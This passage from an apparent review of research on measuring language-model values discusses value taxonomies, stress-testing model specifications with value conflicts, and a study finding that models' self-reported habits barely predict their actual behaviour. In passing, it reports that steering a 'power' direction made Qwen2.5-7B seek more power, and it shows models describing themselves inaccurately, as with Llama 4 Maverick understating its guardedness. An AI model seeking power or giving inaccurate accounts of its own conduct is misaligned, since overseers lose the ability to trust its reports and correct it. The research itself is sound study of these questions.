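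Training on these values changes behaviour, so they pass the second test. But a change that follows from all 15 values can't be credited to any one of them, and may be a side effect of the training method or the data. The labels were also uneven, with human annotators finding the intended value in 99 per cent of the examples for violence but only 38 per cent of those for empathy. The annotators may expect empathy from every assistant and no longer notice it.

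Arora and colleagues rejected Schwartz's framework because of its questionnaire, whose items presume a being with consistent preferences about the world and don't suit a conversation. Other researchers have trained values such as benevolence and achievement into models, and the direction for power inside Qwen2.5-7B made that model seek more power. Values from either kind of list can therefore change what a model does, but Arora and colleagues did not test whether one kind does so more precisely.

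### Using value conflicts to find gaps in a developer's rules

A long list of values can also be used to generate hard cases. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) paired values from the list of 3,307 found in Claude's conversations to create more than 300,000 requests in which a model could not easily satisfy both. One request was whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4's answer supported the lower price, while GPT-4.1's stressed profitability.

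The team gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and graded each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). They used the standard deviation of the grades to measure how much the models disagreed. In more than 70,000 cases the models disagreed widely, with some favouring a value that others opposed.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. It was 5 to 13 times as common for all five to break at least one of its principles in cases where the 12 models disagreed strongly. The specification often contradicted itself in these cases, for instance by requiring models to assume good intentions but also to withhold information that could be dangerous.

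The result shows that a fine-grained list is useful for generating specific conflicts, and a specification is more likely to fail on these than on general ones. Ten values form only 45 pairs, while 3,307 form about 5.5 million. The result does not show that 3,307 values describe behaviour better than ten, because the predictor is disagreement between models, not any model's score on a value. Schwartz's theory could still have supplied the example about internet prices, since equity belongs to universalism and commercial success to achievement or power, on the opposite side of his circle. To compare the two lists, a study would need to generate the same number of requests from each and count the contradictions those requests expose.

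The grading was also a weak point. Three language models judged whether answers complied with the specification, and their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Claude models did most of the other grading, on values that came from Claude's own conversations.

### A reliable questionnaire that does not predict behaviour

When questionnaires predict a model's behavior poorly, those who want new taxonomies can blame the human concepts, while those who keep Schwartz's scale can blame badly adapted items. Contreras tested the first explanation. Earlier studies that found a gap between what models report and what they do had all used concepts designed for people, so the gap might have disappeared with concepts designed for models.

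His questionnaire, about refusals, disclaimers and similar habits, went to 25 models 30 times. Of the 240 items that asked for a rating, he kept 100, which formed five factors:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** originality, confidence and opinions.
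- **Verbosity:** preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

This instrument has excellent internal consistency by the usual standards. Every factor has an alpha of at least 0.93, well above the alphas for Rationality and Self-Competence in the five-factor value system.

He then collected 2,500 answers to 20 ordinary requests that gave the models a chance to show these habits. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows how well the ratings agreed across the 25 models. The last column gives the estimated correlation between self-report and human ratings after correcting both for measurement error.

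| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human and language-model ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | – |

Noisy human ratings can't explain the low figures. The ratings were reliable enough that a perfect predictor would have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. The clearest case is guardedness, which people rated more reliably than any other factor. They also agreed well with the language models about it, yet the models' own reports didn't predict those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

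Verbosity is the partial exception, perhaps because it is easy to observe and has little moral significance. But its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Borrowed human concepts can't fully explain the gap between self-report and behavior, because the study drew its concepts from what models do and the gap remained. The study also shows that a high alpha isn't evidence that a scale predicts behavior. The interval for the average correlation has an upper limit of 0.18, so self-report was at best a weak guide overall for these models and requests. The result is less conclusive for any single factor because the intervals are wide with only 25 models.

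The format may be part of the problem. Contreras also wrote items that described a situation and offered four responses. These ranked the models in an order unrelated to the one from the rating items (average correlation −0.07), although both sets covered the same habits. Models may answer questionnaires in a way that doesn't carry over to conversation. That would affect both Schwartz's PVQ-RR and the word lists behind ValueLex, in addition to any agreement bias. It would not directly affect priorities inferred from choices or the five-factor system, which Ye and colleagues derived from advice.

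Contreras has released the answers and ratings, and researchers could use them to compare the two taxonomies more fairly than anyone has so far. They could use the same scorer to rate the answers to half of the requests on Schwartz's ten values and on the five factors, then predict how people rated the answers to the other half, leaving out each of the 17 developers in turn. The main obstacle is again the small number of models. By his estimate, confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and distinguishing two taxonomies that differ by a few points would take many more.
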